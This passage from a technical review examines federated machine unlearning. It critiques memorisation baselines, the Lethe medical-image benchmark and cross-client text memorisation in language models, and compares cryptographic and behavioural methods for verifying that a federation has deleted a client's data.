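One explanation fits the figures closely. Suppose the software drew each client's 5,000 images separately from all 50,000, instead of dealing them out like cards. Each departing image would then have a chance of $1-0.9^9$, or about 61%, of also belonging to at least one of the other nine clients. If the retrained models got all of those images right and 74.79% of the others, their accuracy on the forget set would be

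$$0.613 \times 100\% + 0.387 \times 74.79\% \approx 90.2\%.$$

The published figure is 90.31%. With 20 clients, the overlap would be 62%, and the models would have to get about 97% of the shared images right to match the published total. With 50 clients, the overlap would be 63%, and they would have to get about 90% right. This agrees with the looser fit suggested above.

I inferred this from a few totals, and the public code should show whether it is correct. If it is, most of the "deleted" images in the evenly split experiments stayed in the retain set, and the retrained baseline is too lenient for the forget set as a whole. The large differences between unlearning methods would remain, because every method was tested on the same data. But the results at an alpha of 10, which show no such gap, would be more reliable evidence of what happens when clients hold similar but separate records.

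### Several clients leaving at once

Information that many clients share can become unique to the forget set if most of those clients leave together. Wei and colleagues removed two, four, six and eight clients from a federation of ten whose data were split unevenly. The retrained models' accuracy on the 80% of deleted images with the lowest memorisation scores fell from 90.17% with two clients removed to 79.87% with four, 69.03% with six and 49.82% with eight.

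After eight clients were removed, retrained models misclassified about half of the supposedly ordinary images. At that point, it no longer makes sense to count only the top 20% of images as memorised. A cut-off on the memorisation score, such as Feldman's 0.5, would let the memorised group grow as more data are deleted.

FedMemPrune stayed between 6 and 7.5 points above the published baselines in the top group, although the ranking procedure probably made these baselines too low as well. With eight clients removed, FedMemPrune took nearly as long as retraining. Its unevenness score for the two remaining clients was 0.417, compared with 0.120 for retraining.

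Clients that leave together have to be treated as one forget set, as do two copies of the same scan. Otherwise, the baseline will still include the data those clients had in common.

### Deletions scattered across clients

Wei and colleagues tested 5,000 deletions scattered across all ten clients. When the data were split evenly, the accuracy gap between FedMemPrune and the retrained models was 5.33 points in the top group. When the data were split unevenly, that gap was only 1.00 point (22.40% for FedMemPrune and 21.40% for the retrained models), and the largest gap in any group was 4.00 points.

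The uneven version is also more believable. Its retrained models got 74.57% of the deleted images and 74.89% of the test images right, and these figures should be similar if the deleted images were a random sample. In the even version, the retrained models got 73.84% of the test images right but 89.65% of the deleted images, close to the 89.9% expected from the overlap calculation above.

An uneven split seems to matter less here because each client loses only about a tenth of its images on average, so a client with most of the cat images still has most of them afterwards. Real deletion requests could be concentrated in one class. If patients with one rare disease all withdrew after a data leak, the deletions would be scattered across hospitals, but the retain set would have almost no examples of the disease left.

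All of these results come from simulations on photos 32 pixels wide, with at most 50 clients whose data differ only in the mix of classes.

### What changes with medical images

Chen and Shu's Lethe benchmark uses medical images, some of them divided by hospital. For most of the classification datasets, though, it still uses a small network and a Dirichlet split with 20 clients and an alpha of 0.1. The benchmark covers eight kinds of task, including classifying scans, outlining polyps, cleaning up low-dose CT images and answering questions about X-rays, and tests twelve unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, FedEraser, FedRecovery, FedCARE and NoT.

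The table shows how often models correctly classified the departing client's images.

| Images | Original, alpha of 0.1 | Retrained, alpha of 0.1 | Retrained, alpha of 0.5 | Retrained, alpha of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 48.5% | 40.7% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| Organs in CT scans | 14.8% | 8.1% | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| Colon tissue | 5.4% | 2.3% | 47.9% | 54.6% |
| Retinal scans | 23.3% | 9.2% | 62.5% | 85.5% |

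The original model recognised only 5.4% of the colon images. It seems to have barely learned them, so its accuracy on them had little room to fall after unlearning. Chen and Shu describe these images as an easy case for unlearning because other clients cover the departing client's classes, but if those clients covered the classes well, the original model should have recognised far more of the images.

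The result was very different when the data were divided by real hospitals. The benchmark includes tissue slides from five hospitals and treats each hospital as one client. Models retrained without one hospital still classified 78.4% of its images correctly, compared with 68.7% for images from the remaining hospitals. There are two classes, so guessing would get about half right. Removing a hospital evidently doesn't have to affect a model the way removing most of a class does, and an alpha of 0.1 may poorly represent hospitals that all treat the same disease.

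Results can also differ between datasets with similar tasks. After retraining, accuracy for the departing client fell from 49% to 23.5% on questions about radiology images but stayed at about 50% on questions about pathology images.

A damaged model can produce almost any forgetting score when a client's data are very uneven. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the departing client's data was 0% for blood cells and 100% for retinal scans. The model was useless in both cases, with accuracy on the retained data of 7.3% for blood cells and 33.0% for retinal scans. A model that gives every image the same label would behave like this, scoring 100% if the departing client has only that class and 0% if it has no images of that class.

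### Do the rankings hold?

Chen and Shu find that methods that preserve accuracy form one cluster with no clear winner, and that only the methods based on gradient ascent are significantly worse. However, they ranked the methods by accuracy on retained data, which does not measure how well each one forgot. The comparison also had little statistical power, because with twelve methods and four datasets, the test they used normally requires two average ranks to differ by about eight places to be significantly different.

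The results for the departing client's own images show that closeness to retraining depends heavily on the setting:

- **The split.** On blood cells, FedEraser was 3.8 points from retraining at an alpha of 0.1, the third closest of the eight methods that left a usable model. At an alpha of 1, it was 9.1 points away and the furthest of the eight.
- **The dataset.** BFU, which treats unlearning as a Bayesian update, was within 0.1 points of retraining on blood cells at an alpha of 0.1. On the other three datasets in the table above, it ruined the model.
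- **The network.** FedQUIT trains the model to imitate a version of itself with the correct answer suppressed. On CT scans with the small network, it scored 7.9% and retraining scored 8.1%. With a ResNet-18, the scores were 4.8% and 32.1%.

The choice of network changed the baseline too. Retrained models classified 9.2% of the departing client's retinal scans correctly with the small network and 98.4% with the ResNet-18. So whether a client's data are ordinary or unusual depends on the network as well as the data.

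Accuracy and membership tests can also lead to different conclusions about the same method. FedRecovery's accuracy on blood cells was within 1.5 points of retraining at all three alphas, but it had the highest score in the calibrated membership test described earlier.

Chen and Shu recommend testing on harder requests, such as removing the only client with a certain class, and report that this widens the differences between methods. But for six of the methods that preserve accuracy, the range of accuracy on retained data shrank from 5.1 to 4.5 points on blood cells, from 6.9 to 3.9 on CT scans and from 6.0 to 4.7 on colon tissue. The wider spread came from FedCARE, whose accuracy fell to 38.8% on blood cells, and BFU, which scored zero. Removing a client with a unique class is still a sensible test, but retained accuracy is the wrong measure for it.

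### Deleting some of one hospital's images

For deletions within a client, the benchmark removes a random 10% of the images. According to the experiment's description, this is done for every client, but the results table refers to one client. If the table is right, the deletion is concentrated in one client instead of spread across all of them.

The sets of deleted images tested appear to be very small. All the published accuracies for deleted blood-cell images are multiples of 1/42, which would fit 14 images tested in three runs. FedQUIT's 45.2% and retraining's 38.1% would then differ by three correct answers out of 42. The endoscopy accuracies similarly fit just 13 images.

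The larger failures are still informative. Gradient ascent kept the blood-cell model usable, with 66.6% accuracy on retained images, but lowered the CT model's accuracy to 5.7%, a failure that testing only on blood cells would have missed. For outlining polyps and answering medical questions, deleting 10% of the data changed most methods' accuracy only slightly, so accuracy is as uninformative here as it was for polyp images when a whole client left.

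### Text that crosses between clients

When a language model is trained across several clients, a prompt from one client can make it reproduce text from another client's training data. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, in federations of three clients with 27,000 training texts each. The clients held different kinds of text, such as patients' messages to doctors about different groups of conditions.

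To measure leakage from client $k$ in response to prompts from client $j$, they:

1. took the opening 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of 4,000 texts from client $j$;
2. had the model continue each opening;
3. searched the endings of 4,000 of client $k$'s texts for the ten most similar to each continuation;
4. ran a plagiarism detector on those ten, looking for copied wording, paraphrases or shared ideas.

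The memorisation ratio $\mathrm{MR}_{j\to k}$ is the share of openings that led to at least one match. When $j$ and $k$ are the same client, it measures memorisation within that client.

| Task | Within a client | Between clients |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising abstracts | 0.342% | 0.046% |
| Medical dialogue | 1.533% | 1.446% |
| Medical questions | 1.450% | 0.813% |
| Classifying sentences | 0% | 0% |

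Classification produced no matches because the detector requires at least 50 matching characters and the model's answers were usually one token long, so the result is not evidence of privacy.

Udsa and colleagues conclude that prompting a model with the openings of a client's texts brings out more memorised text from that client than from others. Their results show this clearly for summaries and medical questions, but not for dialogue. In dialogue, outputs prompted by the first client's openings matched that client's own texts 1.45% of the time and the other two clients' texts 1.525% and 1.5% of the time. Each rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so these differences could easily be chance.

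Training and prompting choices also affected the rate. FedProx, a version of federated averaging that keeps each client's model closer to the global one, raised the rate for medical questions from 1.450% to 3.675% within clients and from 0.813% to 2.146% between clients. Short openings usually gave higher rates than long ones. For summaries, the rate between clients was 0.188% with 10-token openings and 0.004% with 100-token openings.

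These ratios do not measure memorisation, because they do not compare the model with one that never saw client $k$'s texts. In one published match, a continuation about high blood pressure, high cholesterol and triglycerides resembled another client's message listing the same problems. A model could easily produce that phrase without having seen the message. The detector also flagged some incoherent, repetitive output as copied ideas, so Udsa and colleagues filtered out the most repetitive cases.

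### Testing whether a model has forgotten a passage

Suppose a hospital deletes a patient's message, and prompting the model with the message's opening no longer produces the rest. Another hospital's prompt about similar symptoms might still produce it. Udsa and colleagues did not test unlearning, but their dialogue results suggest that testing only with the deleted text's opening could miss much of what can still be extracted.

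The right comparison is again with retrained models given the same prompts, since they may also produce the passage if its wording is common.

This check is awkward to run because the remaining hospitals have the prompts, the departing hospital has the passage, and neither should send its text to the other. The departing hospital could write its own short, general prompts about the same symptoms, since short openings were often the most effective.

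At a match rate of 0.046%, a test needs about 6,500 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one match, and that rate counts matches with any of 4,000 texts. For one particular passage, it is more practical to measure the probability that the model gives the passage after each prompt and compare it with the probability from retrained models. This can reveal a trace of the passage long before the model writes it out.

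### Unlearning in federated language models

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that requests to remove specific text are the most common kind of unlearning request for language models. It defines the goal as a model that no longer memorises the deleted content and preserves everything else, rather than one that matches a retrained model. This is practical when retraining is too expensive, but it leaves testers without a baseline for phrases that a model would produce even without training on the deleted text.

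Studies of federated unlearning have begun to vary how the text to be forgotten is spread across clients. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses two arrangements. In the nearly even one, five clients share a set of questions and answers to be forgotten. In the uneven one, three clients hold text about hazardous biology, three hold text about cyberattacks and one holds material from a different domain. The main measure is performance on the forget set as a whole, so a few passages that the model has not forgotten could go unnoticed in the average, as happens with images.

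*FIRM* (2026) combines clients' forgetting and retention updates in a single round. It reports better general performance than other methods at a similar level of forgetting on two of its three benchmarks. For each request, a client either contributes data to forget or helps preserve what the model should keep. A hospital that wants to delete one patient's messages and keep the rest would have to do both. The paper leaves such mixed roles, and more varied clients, to future work.

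## Can a client check a deletion without trusting the server?

A client can check part of a deletion without trusting the server. Cryptography can prove that the server carried out an agreed calculation, but not that the calculation made the model forget a particular record. Tests on the model can give strong evidence that a record still influences it, but only weak evidence that the influence is gone.

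### Running the procedure and removing the record

Nguyen and colleagues' framework for verifiable federated unlearning, VeriFUL, defines a deletion as correct if the operator ran the agreed procedure exactly as specified, and as complete if the record's influence is gone from the model.

Suppose a hospital asks its federation to delete one patient's scan, and the agreed procedure is 30 more rounds of training on everyone else's data. Even if the server runs all 30 rounds correctly, the deletion could still be incomplete, because the model may have the scan memorised if it was unusual. Wei and colleagues found that further training can leave the most memorised images almost as memorised as before.

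If the scan is an ordinary one, models trained with and without it produce almost the same outputs for it. A server that ignores the deletion request may therefore pass any test that a retrained model would pass, even though it has broken its promise to delete the scan.

### Why the finished model cannot settle the matter

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that unlearning is a property of the procedure, because the same parameters could arise from training with or without the deleted example.

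If a model's only parameter is the average of its training data, training on the values 2, 4 and 6 gives a parameter of 4, and so does training on 2 and 6 alone. Someone who sees only the final parameter can't tell whether the training data included the record with the value 4.

Neural networks train in many small steps, each based on an average over a batch of examples. A batch with a certain photo and a batch without it can produce nearly the same step, so two different datasets can produce nearly the same model. A model's closeness to a retrained one therefore doesn't prove that anyone unlearned anything. According to Thudi and colleagues, even the full sequence of intermediate models recorded during training can't formally prove that a certain example was absent. They conclude that an operator can offer auditors only a claim to have used an algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

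This fits the definition of unlearning as matching the distribution of retrained models, since a distribution is also a property of a procedure. But the argument is about which models are possible, and a tester can still ask which are likely. A model trained without the photo of the cat in the jumper could still give it the recorded label, but models trained with the photo are 9.5 times as likely to do so.

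An auditable procedure can still be ineffective, as the 30 rounds of further training show. Proof that the server followed the procedure is of little use to the patient until someone has established that it works.

### What tests on the model can still do

Suppose the hospital names three unusual scans before the deletion. Afterwards, the model's outputs on all three resemble those of models trained on the scans, and hardly any model retrained without them produces similar outputs. That is good evidence of a failure, but it doesn't identify the cause. The server may have skipped the procedure, the procedure may be weak, or another hospital may hold copies of the scans.

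A pass is harder to interpret, because the test may be unable to detect remaining traces of the data. It is also weak evidence of what the server did. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat tests on the model as a supplement to proofs of execution.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, distinguishes behavioural methods, which test a model's responses, from parametric methods, which examine its parameters or quantities derived from them. The same model can pass one check and fail another, and research has found that a dishonest provider can defeat verification.

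### Proving that the server did the calculation

VeriFUL includes three ways to support a claim of correctness:

- **Zero-knowledge proofs** convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, a remaining hospital could prove that it computed its update as agreed without showing its scans.
- **Trusted hardware** runs code in a protected part of a processor and signs a report of which code it loaded. The report doesn't guarantee that the code ran to the end without interference, and limited memory makes this approach hard to use with large models.
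- **A shared ledger** keeps a permanent record of requests and of hashes, short codes computed from each version of the model. This prevents anyone from rewriting the history, but a wrong result can have a perfectly valid hash.

VeriFUL proposes a design but reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that the design works. Its worked example covers individual records. A hospital deletes some patients' records from a cancer-treatment model, and the other participants produce proofs that the hospital or an outside auditor can check. The suggested unlearning method freezes the existing model and trains small added components on the remaining data. A proof could confirm that every step was followed even though the frozen parameters, which were trained on the deleted records, had not changed.

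Some of VeriFUL's suggested pass marks conflict with using a retrained model as the standard. One requires performance on the deleted data to drop by more than 90%, but retrained models usually still classify most deleted images correctly. Perfect unlearning would therefore often fail this check, and a method that forced errors could pass it. VeriFUL also lists reversibility as a goal, so that clients can withdraw a deletion request and have the forgotten knowledge restored. This is a drawback for a patient who wants permanent erasure, because someone must keep whatever is needed to restore that knowledge.

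#### Checking a subtraction with hashes

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, give the departing client a proof of one specific calculation. Their system, VerFU, is meant for vehicles, cameras and phones that train a model through servers on drones. It works as follows:

1. Each remaining client computes a hash of its update for the current round. The departing client computes a hash of the sum of all its past updates. All of them commit to their hashes, so that they can't change them later.
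2. The clients send the updates themselves in encrypted form. The server adds the remaining clients' updates and subtracts the departing client's total without decrypting anything.
3. The clients decrypt the result and reveal their hashes.
4. The departing client combines the hashes and compares them with the hash of the result.

The hash satisfies $h(a+b)=h(a)\,h(b)$. For a single parameter, it can be written as $h(x)=g^x$, for a fixed $g$ in a group where recovering $x$ from $g^x$ is impractical. If the remaining clients' updates are 3 and 4 and the departing client's total is 5, the correct result is 2. The client computes $g^3g^4/g^5=g^2$, which matches the hash of that result. If the server had subtracted only 4, the result would be 3, and its hash, $g^3$, would not match.

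The proof assumes that the clients are honest. They also share a decryption key, so their updates stay private only if none of them gives it to the server. Unlike a behavioural test, the check doesn't require the client's original records, so a hospital could still run it after erasing its scans.

Xu and colleagues simulated 500 devices, 20 of which took part in each round. On MNIST, computation on the device took about 35 minutes. Encryption and decryption accounted for nearly all of that time, and the check took about 12 seconds. A zero-knowledge method they tried for comparison took about half an hour on MNIST and nearly seven hours on EMNIST, even though the network was small.

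The VerFU paper reports accuracy on test images but does not measure whether the model forgot anything. The model may not have forgotten, because the other clients' later updates still depend on the subtracted updates, and a planted backdoor survived all three subtraction methods in Gao and colleagues' MNIST test. VerFU also can remove only a whole client's contribution. A client's updates mix the effects of all its records, so the client has no separate total to subtract for one photo.

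#### Forcing the server to include an update

*EFU* (Mohammadi, Tsouvalas et al., 2025) has the client do the unlearning and uses encryption to stop the server from leaving out the resulting update. In each round, every client encrypts its update and supplies part of a decryption key. The combined key decrypts only the sum of all that round's updates, so if the server drops one client's update, it can't decrypt the rest.

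The client relies on a mathematical argument that the server can't recover any other sum, and receives no certificate. The argument assumes that the encryption is secure, that at least one client refuses to help make a different key, and that clients encrypt and unlearn honestly. The encryption doesn't control which version of the model the operator later deploys.

EFU is also meant to hide that a client is unlearning. To save computation, each client replaces its parameters with 64 representative values and encrypts only those. The server also receives an unencrypted list of which parameter has which value. The security argument covers only the encrypted values, so it doesn't rule out that the list could reveal an unlearning update. Hiding deletions from the server would also prevent it from documenting them for a regulator.

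EFU can handle single examples, because the client chooses which records to unlearn. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, accuracy on forgotten classes was 13.06%, against 13.72% for retraining. But for the deletion of a random 10% of a client's images, Mohammadi and colleagues report only test accuracy, which was 92.43%, against 93.76% for retraining. So even with proof that the server included the update, there is no evidence that the update made the model forget those images. Their unlearning method rewards the model for misclassifying deleted images, so it could easily make the model misclassify ordinary ones that a retrained model would classify correctly.

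### Looking for fingerprints and drawing pictures

A behavioural check needs less cooperation from the server, provided the client can obtain the model actually in use. In *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, 2026), each client adds a faint pattern, or fingerprint, to its updates during training. After leaving, the client queries the model with marked data and measures how much influence the fingerprint still has. It accepts the deletion if the influence is below a threshold.

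The fingerprint was absent after unlearning on all three datasets tested (everyday photos, handwritten characters and chest X-rays). However, Goswami and colleagues don't define the influence measure, give the threshold or report error rates. They also don't show the check failing on a model that hasn't unlearned the client. Without that comparison, a pass could mean the fingerprint faded during ordinary training, which can also happen to VeriFi's markers and to backdoors.

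The check covers a client's whole contribution rather than a single scan. The unlearning method in the same paper was 1.8 to 3.1 times as fast as retraining, but it needs stored updates from each client, which secure aggregation would hide from the server. Goswami and colleagues describe its privacy guarantee as formal but don't publish a proof or a value for $\varepsilon$.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Forgetting to Witness*, try to make the model's remaining knowledge visible. Their test, Skyeye, runs on the client's machine and trains an image generator using feedback from two models. A discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the unlearned model scores how well each image fits a requested label. If the unlearned model still recognises the digit 3, its scores should lead the generator to draw one. The client then looks at the images and decides whether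 they resemble the deleted data.

Wang and colleagues tested Skyeye on MNIST and on 400 face photos, ten for each of 40 people. When they retrained models without one digit or one person, the generator could no longer draw the missing digit or face, although it could draw the others. This shows that Skyeye can recognise a successful deletion of a whole class, but not that it would catch a weak unlearning method, because every deletion in the test used full retraining.

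Skyeye doesn't prove that the server followed the unlearning procedure, and it isn't designed to test single examples. A generator can produce an ordinary picture of a cat whether or not the model retains a particular training image of a cat in a jumper. The unlearning method proposed alongside Skyeye also has the server collect the records being deleted, which a hospital may be unable or unwilling to send.

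### Putting a mathematical limit on what remains

Certified unlearning provides a proven limit on how much the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for federations with no server, in which clients exchange models with their neighbours.

Let $\tilde{X}$ be the unlearned models and $X_r$ the models retrained without the deleted records. For every set $W$ of possible models, the guarantee requires

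$$\Pr[\tilde{X}\in W]\le e^\varepsilon\Pr[X_r\in W]+\delta$$

and the same inequality with $\tilde{X}$ and $X_r$ swapped. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a closer match.

The set $W$ could contain all the models that give the jumper photo its recorded label. If 10% of retrained models are in $W$, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is negligible, then the share of unlearned models in $W$ must be between about 4% and 27%. The guarantee therefore limits both surviving memorisation and excessive forgetting for each deleted example.

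The $\varepsilon$ guarantee also limits how well any membership test can work, including tests not yet invented. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models can flag at most about 2.7% of unlearned ones. With an $\varepsilon$ of 5, the limit rises to about 99%, which is almost no protection.

#### How the correction works

The client that deletes records estimates how the model would have changed without them:

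$$x^\Delta=\frac{1}{n-m}\hat{H}^{-1}\sum_{\xi\in U}\nabla F(x,\xi).$$

Here $n$ is the client's number of records, $m$ is the number deleted, and $U$ is the set of deleted records. The sum is over the gradients of the loss for those records, and $\hat{H}$ is the curvature of the loss on the client's remaining records. The client adds random noise to hide the error in this estimate and sends the correction through the network. Every client adds $1/N$ of it to its own model, where $N$ is the number of clients.

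The standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma=\frac{2ML^2m^2}{\lambda^3n^2\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

$L$ limits how steep the loss can be, $M$ limits how quickly its curvature can change, and $\lambda$ is the loss's minimum curvature. The noise grows with the square of the number of deletions, so for a hospital with 5,000 scans, deleting 1,000 requires a million times as much noise as deleting one.

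The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, meets the first condition if its loss includes a small penalty on large parameters. Deep neural networks don't meet it, and Wu and colleagues leave them to future work.

The published proof also has some gaps. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained model with added noise, although the definition refers to ordinary retraining. It assumes that all clients delete records at once, but averaging their corrections also averages their noise. With ten clients, this makes the noise smaller than the formula requires by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. The proof also uses the curvature across all clients' remaining data, while each client in the algorithm uses only the curvature of its own data. These curvatures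 may differ considerably when the data are non-IID.

#### Results with and without the required conditions

Wu and colleagues tested deleting a random 10% of each client's records in a federation of ten clients. The table shows results for clients connected in a ring, with data split unevenly among them (alpha = 0.3).

| Data and model | Split | Test accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, unlearned | Membership test, retrained | Membership test, unlearned |
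|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Even | 86.34% | 86.63% | 52.29% | 51.96% |
| MNIST, logistic regression | Uneven | 86.59% | 86.95% | 50.27% | 50.69% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Even | 58.99% | 55.28% | 50.25% | 50.72% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Uneven | 51.68% | 45.06% | 50.40% | 50.20% |

Unlearning took about 97% less time than retraining. Test accuracy matched retraining on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, where the guarantee doesn't apply, it was 3.7 points lower with the even split and 6.6 points lower with the uneven one. The membership results are averages near 50% even for the retrained models, so they are weak evidence about individual records. The paper also doesn't report $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ for these experiments, so it isn't clear how strong the guarantee would have been even for logistic regression.

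An audit like the one by Sarmasarkar and colleagues can show that a claimed $\varepsilon$ is too low, but it can't confirm the claim. Confirming it requires a valid proof for the type of model in use and evidence that everyone followed the algorithm. In Wu and colleagues' design, the client calculates its own correction and noise but has to trust the others to apply them. Since applying the correction is just addition, a hash check like VerFU's could in principle confirm that step.
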